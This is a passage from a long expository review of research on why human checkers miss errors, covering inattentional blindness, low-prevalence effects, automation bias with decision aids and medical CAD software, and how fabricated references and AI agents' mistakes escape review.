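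Hults and colleagues think researchers use the term "inattentional blindness" too freely. By their definition, the object must be entirely unexpected, and people must be able to do their main task without noticing it. If a reviewer is told to look for any kind of error, missing one doesn't strictly fit this definition, because every error is part of the task. The reviewer is dividing attention between several kinds of error, and will have some kinds more in mind than others. The distinction could matter to employers choosing reviewers. Tests of cognitive ability predict how well people divide their attention, but in a meta-analysis of 38 articles they hardly predicted who would notice something entirely unexpected.

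### People notice more than they report

All these experiments rely on people saying whether they noticed something. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested how far such answers can be trusted, in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side at the same time. Afterwards, 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 64% chose the correct side, when guessing would give 50%. If each of them either knew the answer or guessed, about 27% of this group knew.

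In some of the later experiments, some participants saw no extra object but answered the same question. Comparing the two groups separates sensitivity (how well people detect the object) from the criterion (how readily they say yes). In the fifth experiment, 71% of people who saw an extra object said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those who saw none. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and a cautious criterion. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84% of those who saw an extra object would have said yes, along with 16% of those who saw none. On this model, caution accounted for nearly half of the apparent blindness. People may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that noticing it would suggest they had neglected the cross.

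The result is for groups, so it doesn't show which individuals had seen the line, and a flash lasting a fifth of a second is very different from a tumour on 17 slices of a scan. But the surgeons with the camera may also have seen more than they first reported. Only 4 of the 32 said they had noticed anything unusual, although 13 reported at least one of the two objects when the researchers asked about each by name. Some of the extra nine may have said yes because they wanted to have seen the objects. If all nine really had, they noticed something wrong but didn't think it worth mentioning, which is a failure to act on an error rather than a failure to notice it.

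### Opening the right readings without taking them in

Complacency researchers have also found evidence that looking is not enough to catch errors. In earlier work, moving the automated gauges to the centre of the display did not help people catch the automation's failures. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges over the manual task, so that anyone doing the task had the gauges in view, and still found the complacency effect.

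In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined the problem more closely with the simulated life-support system from the Bahner experiments. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with an automated aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Seven of those 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had.

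Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who followed it had made the checks without attending to what they saw. This seems plausible, but the times alone are weak evidence for it, because anyone who spots a contradiction will stop to examine it. The two groups had spent equally long on each reading during the earlier faults, so those times did not predict which students would miss the error.

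A second experiment tested the explanation directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Eleven of 88 students had accepted it:

| What the 11 students had done | Number | Where the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Left some necessary readings unopened | 6 | Looking |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 | Noticing |
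| Opened them all and reported the contradiction correctly | 1 | Acting |

Three of the four in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much too low, but they would have seen a normal flow if the aid had been right. They may never have registered the true reading, or they may have registered it but misremembered it because they had accepted the diagnosis. Generally poor memory is unlikely to explain the error, since only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

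With 11 people, the proportions are rough. But the experiment is valuable because it sorts misses by cause, and all three causes appeared among people with the same training and the same screen.

Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer session, students who had seen the early failure slowly regained much of their trust in the aid as it got 20 more diagnoses right, but they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one, though the groups were small.

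### Reading past a repeated word

People miss errors in the same way when they proofread ordinary text. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2019) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences, some of which had "the" or a noun twice in a row, and asked after each sentence whether it contained an error. Readers detected 90% of the repeated nouns but only 46% of the repeated instances of "the". Even when their eyes had rested on both copies of "the", they detected the repetition only 66% of the time.

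Readers also have trouble with words in the wrong order. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) asked people whether strings of words were grammatical. People were slower and less accurate at rejecting "the white was cat big" than "the white was cat slowly". Only the first becomes a proper sentence when two words are swapped.

These readers knew that some sentences contained errors, so this is not inattentional blindness in the strict sense. Staub and colleagues suggest that readers who see "the" twice assume their eyes landed on the same word again. That is usually the better explanation, because eyes often return to a word and printed text rarely repeats one. On this view, readers miss the error partly because it is rare, and suspecting an error at every repeated "the" would waste a lot of time.

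### Rare errors

Research on rare signals began with radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more submarines as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, and the rate changed little after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

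The vigilance decrement is a change over time within one session, while the low-prevalence effect is a difference between tasks, with people missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also points out that people in vigilance experiments watch for signals that soon vanish, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Monitoring an autopilot is closer to what Mackworth's observers did, and checking a finished report is closer to the radiologist's work.

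Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with artificial baggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their main result, that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches of mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes further experiments with trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

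In real screening, targets are often rarer than in the laboratory. Of every 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram in North America, three or four have cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity probably contributes to these misses, but the rates don't show how much, because nobody knows how many targets the same people would have caught if targets had been common.

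### An ideal observer misses rare errors too

Some of the low-prevalence effect is reasonable. Suppose that each item a reviewer looks at gives an impression of how suspicious it is. For sound items the impressions vary around 0, and for faulty items around 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The sensitivity d′ is then 2. An ideal observer, who makes the total cost of mistakes as small as possible, reports an error whenever the impression exceeds

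x = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(k·p)] / d′,

where p is the share of items that are faulty and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

If half of the items are faulty and both mistakes are equally bad, x is 1, halfway between the two averages, and the observer catches 84% of the errors. If 1% are faulty, x rises to 3.3, and only about 10% of faulty items look suspicious enough to be caught. The observer's eyesight and attention are the same in both cases, but most items that look fairly suspicious are now sound, so letting them through is the better choice.

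The cost of a miss makes a large difference. In 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty, the ideal observer would do the following:

| A miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Suspicion needed (x) | Errors caught out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

The reviewer in the last row has to raise more than 1,600 alarms to catch 84 errors, so about one alarm in 20 is justified. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to resolve each alarm. Looking up a date takes a minute, but stopping a factory may mean losing a day's production.

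When targets became rare in the 2005 experiment, people's misses rose from 7% to 30%, much less than the calculated rise from 16% to 90% for an ideal observer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. People may have cared more about misses than about false alarms, or adjusted their criterion less than they should have. They could also look again when they were unsure, which the calculation doesn't allow. A sensible reviewer with a fixed ability to recognise errors would also miss a larger share of them when they became rare, so a rise in misses is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

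There is some direct evidence that people's criterion shifts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. The only one that worked gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also raised the number of false alarms, as a shift of criterion would.

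Rewards shift people's priorities too, but perhaps not enough. The formula multiplies prevalence by the harm from a miss, so an ideal observer would give almost the same priority to a common error and to one that is ten times rarer but ten times worse. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and prevalence pulled in opposite directions, prevalence had the stronger effect. Favouring the more common target would be a mistake only if the rewards were large enough to outweigh the difference in prevalence.

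### Giving up early, and drifting off

The calculation assumes that the reviewer has looked at the faulty item. But people also tend to give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) therefore proposed that rarity affects two separate decisions: where people set their criterion, and how long they search before concluding that nothing is there. A person who gives up early can miss a target they would have recognised instantly, because they never looked at it.

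In some experiments, part of the early stopping is barely deliberate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get so used to answering "absent" that they sometimes give the answer before they have finished looking. Reviewers who approve dozens of items in a row with the same click may develop the same habit.

Haste is not the whole explanation, because forcing people to respond more slowly, one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, did not help them find more rare targets. Giving up early can also be the right choice. The longer a reviewer searches without finding anything, the less likely it is that anything is left to find, so under the cost-benefit rule for checks it eventually becomes better to stop. That point comes sooner when errors are rare.

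Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. A person whose mind has wandered is looking at the display while thinking about something else, so explanations based on sensible choices, such as raising a criterion or deciding that further search isn't worth the effort, don't cover these misses. Even the rarer targets were ten times as common as the rarest ones in the 2005 study, and criterion shifts should be larger when targets are rarer, so the balance between the explanations may differ at that lower rate.

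The three explanations predict different behaviour when a reviewer reaches a rare wrong reference. A reviewer who gives up early doesn't open the source. One whose mind wanders opens it but doesn't compare it with the claim. One with a high criterion notices that the source doesn't quite fit the claim, but remembers the hundred references that were fine and decides that they must have misread the source.

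### After the first error

People can also miss an error because they have just found another one. Radiologists noticed decades ago that finding one abnormality in an image makes a second one more likely to go unreported. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the searcher was satisfied with the first find and stopped looking. Many researchers now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses".

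The missed error is usually of a kind the person was looking for, such as a second fracture after a first. *How did I miss that?* uses this to distinguish subsequent search misses from the missed tumour in the lung scans. Errors also don't have to be rare to be missed this way, because someone who finds errors all day can still miss a second one.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. In *Great expectations*, two groups of people who had received slightly different instructions found both targets in 56% and 53% of displays that contained two. Someone who finds 75% of targets would find both 56% of the time even if finding one had no effect on finding the other, so researchers have to compare how often people find second targets with how often they find single ones. The two groups did differ on measures of this kind, although the gap between 56% and 53% was not statistically significant.

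Even that comparison can mislead. If each image has an easy target that people find 90% of the time and a hard one that they find 60% of the time, people will nearly always find the easy one first. They will then find about 60% of the second targets, compared with an average of 75% when each target appears alone. This apparent loss of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the order in which people find the targets. A fair test compares how often people find the same hard target alone and alongside an easy one. Researchers have proposed several measures but have not agreed on a single figure for how much finding one target lowers the chance of finding another.

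They also disagree about the cause. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* lists three theories, which can be illustrated with a reviewer who has just found a wrong date in a report. The reviewer may feel that the job is done and stop reading. They may keep reading but look mainly for more wrong dates, and so miss a wrong name. Or they may still be thinking about the date while reading the next paragraph, which leaves less attention for errors there.

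The original explanation for missing a second target was that people stop searching after finding the first. Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists did not quit quickly after a first find, which refuted this explanation, according to *How did I miss that?*. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has revived it. The researchers hid faint faces in photographs of natural scenes, with one easy face, one hard face or both in a scene, and report evidence that people ended their search too soon. Both findings could be right, because a radiologist has a professional duty to read the whole image, while a volunteer looking for faces has little reason to carry on after finding one. If so, whether reviewers stop early may depend on what they think the job requires.

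Subsequent search misses could partly explain why, in code review, the files near the top of the list had both more comments and more missed bugs. A reviewer who has just written three comments about style may have less attention left for a logic error, or may feel they have already commented enough on that file.

Stopping at the first error is harmless if one error is enough to reject the work and someone then checks all of it again. It is a poor policy if the author corrects only what the reviewer pointed out, because the reviewer may take the correction as a sign that the work is now sound.

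## How a machine's marks and advice steer the search

Finding one error can make a reviewer miss the next, and a machine's mark can have a similar effect. Software that checks scans, documents or code usually marks only a few suspicious places. An unmarked place may have nothing wrong with it, or the software may have missed something.

### Automation bias

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...".

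Complacency is about how closely someone monitors a system, while automation bias is about how they use its output to make a decision. An operator who stops watching an autopilot is complacent, while a radiologist who calls a scan healthy because the software left it unmarked shows automation bias. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Either could cause an omission error, so we can't tell which was responsible by counting misses.

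To show that an aid does harm, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't, on the same events, because following an aid that is usually right is not in itself a bias.

### Six silent events

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison with 80 students on the simulated flight task described earlier. The students kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced each event and told them what to press. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

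The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, while students without it missed 3%. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and the students using it followed the instruction about two-thirds of the time.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
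| 6 events on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which it was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.)

Students did better overall with the aid because it helped on many more events than it hurt. It raised the rate of correct responses by 13 percentage points where it was right, and lowered it by 38 points where it was silent and 66 where it was wrong. The aid failed on 12% of events, and was silent as often as it was wrong. If that split and the size of the effects stayed the same, the overall benefit would disappear at a failure rate of about 20%. The effects might change, though, since people tend to check an aid more after seeing it fail.

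The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who said it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their performance to themselves.

When Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 students working alone, the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone did. The second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have left little attention for the gauges.

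### The engine fire

Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator. When the automated system falsely warned of an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. None was present, yet 67% of the pilots later remembered seeing at least one.

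The shutdowns alone are weak evidence of bias. Ignoring a real fire is much more dangerous than shutting down a healthy engine on an aircraft that can fly without it, so a pilot may sensibly act on a warning that is only probably true. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who faced the same instruments without the warning.

The false memories are harder to excuse. Mosier (2009), *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls them "phantom memories" and reports that the pilots used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier suggests that experience can make this worse, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like on the instruments and may see what they expect. The pilots may have misread the instruments at the time, or they may have filled in the missing signs afterwards. The same uncertainty applies to the students who followed a wrong diagnosis and then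 reported a normal nitrogen flow. Either way, if an investigator asks such a pilot whether they checked, the pilot will sincerely say yes, and the answer will be misleading.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possibly abnormal spots on medical images. The software in the main British studies of mammograms put about two marks on the average case, most of them on harmless tissue. It was supposed to stop people overlooking things, and its makers did not intend it for judging whether a visible spot was cancer.

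Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, chose cases on which the software did badly. Twenty professionals who read mammograms saw 60 cases with the software's marks, and 30 of the cases contained a cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of those 30, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. The readers caught so few of the cancers that the researchers then had 19 other professionals read the same cases without marks.

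| Correct decisions | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Detection of the unmarked cancers fell by more than half. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, but when those are excluded, detection of the remaining unmarked cancers still fell, from 54% without the software to 33% with it.

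The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software did somewhat worse even on cancers it had marked correctly (first row of the table). That difference could easily be chance, but it may mean that these readers were slightly weaker or more reluctant to recall patients.

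Readers with the software may have missed cancers on the blank films because they searched less, or because they saw the cancers and dismissed them. Signal detection theory can help separate these explanations. On blank films, these readers raised false alarms in 6% of healthy cases, compared with 12% for readers without the software. If they had recognised cancers as well as the other group and only become more reluctant to raise an alarm, their detection rate would have been about 32%, compared with 46% for the other group, but it was 21%. So this reluctance could account for a little over half of the difference, and poorer search or recognition for the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation pools readers of different ability. But it fits the view of Alberdi and colleagues that some readers cut their search short and others spotted an abnormality but discounted it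 because the software hadn't marked it.

The readers had some reason to do so. All 20 had used the same software in an earlier trial, in which between one in 12 and one in four of the blank cases contained a cancer. In the new set one in three did, and nobody told the readers. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although that proportion had risen from about 30% to 67%. Five found the marks more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

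In real screening, only a few women in 1,000 have cancer, so an unmarked film is almost always healthy. This makes the lack of a mark more reassuring than it was in the experiment, and readers have fewer chances to notice that the software has become worse. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. They add that a machine-learning system can keep making confident predictions about patients unlike those in its training data, and a busy clinician may have no reason to question them.

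### Cueing one target and missing another

Military researchers encountered the same problem with helmet displays that point soldiers towards targets. In Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, 16 people, half of them from the military, searched simulated hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of the targets, an arrow showed which way to look and turned into a frame once the target was in view. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, but they did not expect to see one.

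The arrow helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. People were also more likely to detect expected targets than unexpected ones, regardless of the targets' priority. Similarly, a reviewer may neglect references while believing that they matter. The arrow and frame drew less attention away from the device when they were tied to positions in the landscape than when they stayed at a fixed place on the display.

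Some of the misses may come from clutter. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Yeh's series of studies, images laid over the scene interfered with detecting small targets that had no cue. A simpler display would reduce that clutter but would do little for someone who has stopped looking beyond the arrow.

Warden and colleagues' own experiment shows why designers want cues anyway. Participants sat in a room with 32 objects made of toy blocks and looked for a particular one through a headset. An arrow cut the average search from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 and errors from 18.8% to 7.3%. But the target was always there and the arrow always pointed to it, so following the arrow blindly carried no risk.

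A wrong cue can also end a search early. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a T among Ls on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no cues. The other two groups saw a red circle on every display with a T and on half of those without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in the group with good cues and 25% of the time in the group with poor cues.

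When a good cue marked an L, people were more likely to miss a T elsewhere, and they gave up sooner on displays without one. Poor cues had neither effect. The group with good cues still had higher overall sensitivity than the group with none (d′ of 2.87 against 2.12).

Moher and colleagues treat early quitting as a drawback of cues, which it is, but it may also have been a sensible response to them. Suppose someone in this experiment sees a circle and finds that the letter inside it is an L. From the proportions above, the chance that there is a T somewhere else is 20% with good cues and 43% with poor ones. Without any cues it is 33%. So people with good cues had the least reason to keep searching, and they searched less. They didn't know the exact figures, but 50 practice displays with feedback may have given them a fair idea.

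Eye movements suggest that people skip some of the unmarked places. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Drew and colleagues (2012) in which people with CAD-style marks looked at less of the display than people without them and missed more targets when a mark was on the wrong item.

Marks don't have to narrow a search. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman found that people made fewer errors when every item in a noisy display was marked, whether or not it was the target. Such marks don't indicate where the target is, so searchers can't use them to decide what to skip. After an eye-tracking follow-up, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) concluded that the marks work by drawing people's attention to items. In the terms used for reviewers, the marks raise the chance of looking at an item but do little to raise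 the chance of noticing the target once they look.

### Who gains and who loses

Reporting only an average can hide these effects. In the earlier British trial, 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms twice, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order. The marks did not significantly change how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data by reader ability and cancer difficulty. The software had marked most of the 45 easier cancers, and its marks raised the 44 weaker readers' detection of these cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the 6 best readers, the marks lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points.

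That is about 32 more cancers caught in 1,980 readings, and 13 fewer in 90. The loss is smaller in total but far more concentrated, and it occurs among the readers a hospital would rely on for difficult cases.

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they set the boundaries between the groups after looking at the data. Some of the six best readers may also have been lucky in the session without marks, and so would have done worse the next time with or without software. The researchers doubt that this explains the result. I would want to see the result repeated in a second set of readers before designing a screening programme around it.

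Newer software makes fewer mistakes, which changes the balance between the errors it prevents and the errors it causes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. An AI system raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which is less than 2% of all the diagnoses, while the AI cut the error rate by more than 9 percentage points. Most hospitals would accept that trade, unless the mistakes attributed to automation bias were in the dangerous cases.

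An AI's marks may also affect how doctors search when they work without it. In colonoscopy, doctors look through a camera for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI systems can draw a box around a suspected one on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI in other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the box. But the study did not assign anyone at random, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could have contributed. The study also doesn't show how often doctors miss adenomas that the AI fails to box while it is running.

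### Highlights in generated text and code

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software can therefore highlight low-probability tokens in the hope of showing a reviewer where the errors are. But an improbable word may be one of several good ways to continue the sentence, and a model can give a high probability to something false, which the software then leaves unmarked.

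In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested highlights with 30 programmers who worked with AI-written code. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. When the highlights marked the tokens a programmer was predicted to need to edit, people finished sooner and made more targeted edits. Both are benefits, but targeted edits help only if the highlights cover the errors. Neither result shows whether the programmers missed more errors in the code that wasn't highlighted.

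The net effect of any such tool depends on how many errors it marks. If a tool marks a share m of the errors, then

share of errors caught = m × (share of marked errors caught) + (1 − m) × (share of unmarked errors caught).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer working alone catches 50% of the errors in a report. When a machine highlights some of the errors, the reviewer catches 90% of those and 30% of the others.

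| Errors that the tool highlights | Errors caught overall | Missed errors that had no highlight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 97% |
| 33% | 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 66% | 82% |
| 90% | 84% | 44% |

The tool lowers the total share of errors caught if it highlights less than a third of them, and raises it if it highlights more. If it highlights 60%, an employer who counts only the total will see an improvement from 50% to 66%. But in the text without highlights, the reviewer now catches fewer than a third of the errors instead of half. If those errors are wrong references and the highlighted ones are clumsy phrases, the report may be worse than before.

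## AI outputs: where the errors fall and how often people find them

A reviewer without a reliable highlighting tool has to guess where the errors are. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that experience has taught people where other people go wrong, but that language models go wrong in different ways. If so, someone who checks AI work as they would check a colleague's will often look in the wrong places.

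### Do models err differently?

Schneier and Sanders contrast the two kinds of mistake on four points.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Mistakes come at the edge of what someone knows | Mistakes can come on very easy questions |
| Clustering | One mistake in calculus makes others likely | Mistakes spread fairly evenly across topics |
| Timing | Mistakes increase with tiredness and distraction | Mistakes come at seemingly random times |
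| Signs of doubt | People who don't know often say so | Models sound equally confident when right and wrong |

Many checking practices fit the kinds of mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments to avoid leaving one in the patient. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI work needs new safeguards, and that developers should try to build models whose mistakes are more like human ones.

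Their description of people is a little too simple. The airline captain who answered "Closed" while looking at his flight bag was dealing with something well within his knowledge, and he showed no doubt.

Models' mistakes also seem to be unevenly spread, at least in scientific reviewing. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Three leading models of late 2025 wrote the AI reviews. The best of them beat each paper's top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, by 60.0% to 48.2%. But the models shared 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not have, and three of these accounted for most of the models' incorrect criticisms. The models didn't know the customary methods of a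 subfield, lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor problems.

Schneier and Sanders would expect a person to have gaps in specialist knowledge. So these models do have weak spots, and a reviewer who knew them could check them first. The essay's conclusion is better supported than its premise, because most of the weak spots are not where a human reviewer's would be.

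Different models may also share weaknesses. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the points they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. That overlap includes sound criticisms as well as mistaken ones, so it is only a hint of shared weaknesses. As a safeguard, Schneier and Sanders propose asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. This helps with mistakes the model makes only some of the time, but not with one it makes every time, and a second model may make that one too.

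AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, can also err in regular ways. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that used websites for them. On an aquarium's site, where Washington State residents have to tick a box to say they live there, the agent consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. On a children's museum's site, which shows all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Anyone who noticed this pattern could start by checking the options that take an extra click.

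Eight of the 12 people in the first of these studies thought that with more practice they would learn what the agent could do and where to focus their checks. They may be right, but the study didn't test this. Researchers would have to ask people to predict which tasks a model will get wrong, then compare the predictions with the results. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly. The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, so a user who had learned how the old model behaved would have had to check what still applied.

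Signs of doubt help only if somebody reads them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, that contained unfilled blanks or notes admitting that some results were hypothetical. One note reads "All values are simulated placeholder results and should be replaced". Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers, but whoever wrote the notes, the authors submitted the papers without acting on them.

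### References that do not exist

Fabricated references are the clearest example of an AI error in a place people seldom check. Human authors misspell names and get years wrong, but they rarely cite a paper that doesn't exist, so looking up every title used to be close to pointless.

A language model can invent a reference even when nobody has asked it for one. A blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), recounts how a researcher in a hurry gave a model complete, correct references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that does not exist and listed the researcher as an author alongside some famous colleagues. The researcher found the invented paper after submitting. A human assistant might have dropped a comma or a page number, and a reviewer expecting that kind of mistake would have checked the formatting rather than whether each paper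 existed.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common fabricated references are. They searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because the source is obscure or the software garbles the title. The share of references without a match was stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they counted only the excess over the old level as fabricated.

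| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 50 |
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 260 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 370 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 480 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

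Under the invented costs used earlier for the long report, spending five minutes opening a source is worthwhile only if more than about 0.6% of references are wrong. A reviewer looking only for fabrications would therefore be right to skip this step for every collection except SSRN. But checking whether a title exists takes perhaps a minute. If that check catches every fabrication, it is worthwhile at any rate above 0.1%, and all four collections exceed that. It would still be tedious, since a reviewer of biomedical articles would look up 370 titles for each fabrication. As models improve and fabrications become rarer, people should miss a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect.

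The fabrications are also thinly spread, which fits what Schneier and Sanders say about clustering. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1. In most papers, then, finding nine sound references gives a checker little reason to trust the tenth. There are exceptions. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

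Fabricated references do not look odd, either. When they name real people as authors, those people have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. In an example from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a survey of research on computing education, the title and venue were real and every listed author was a prominent scholar in the field, but none of them had written the paper. An expert who skims the author list will see familiar names.

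The citing paper's authors are a better clue. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers without them. Small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references than large ones. A reviewer could use these patterns to decide which papers to check, but not which references to check within them.

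### Who finds the fabrications

Most fabricated references get past preprint moderators and journals. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those in arXiv submissions passed the site's moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. Of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% were still in the published version.

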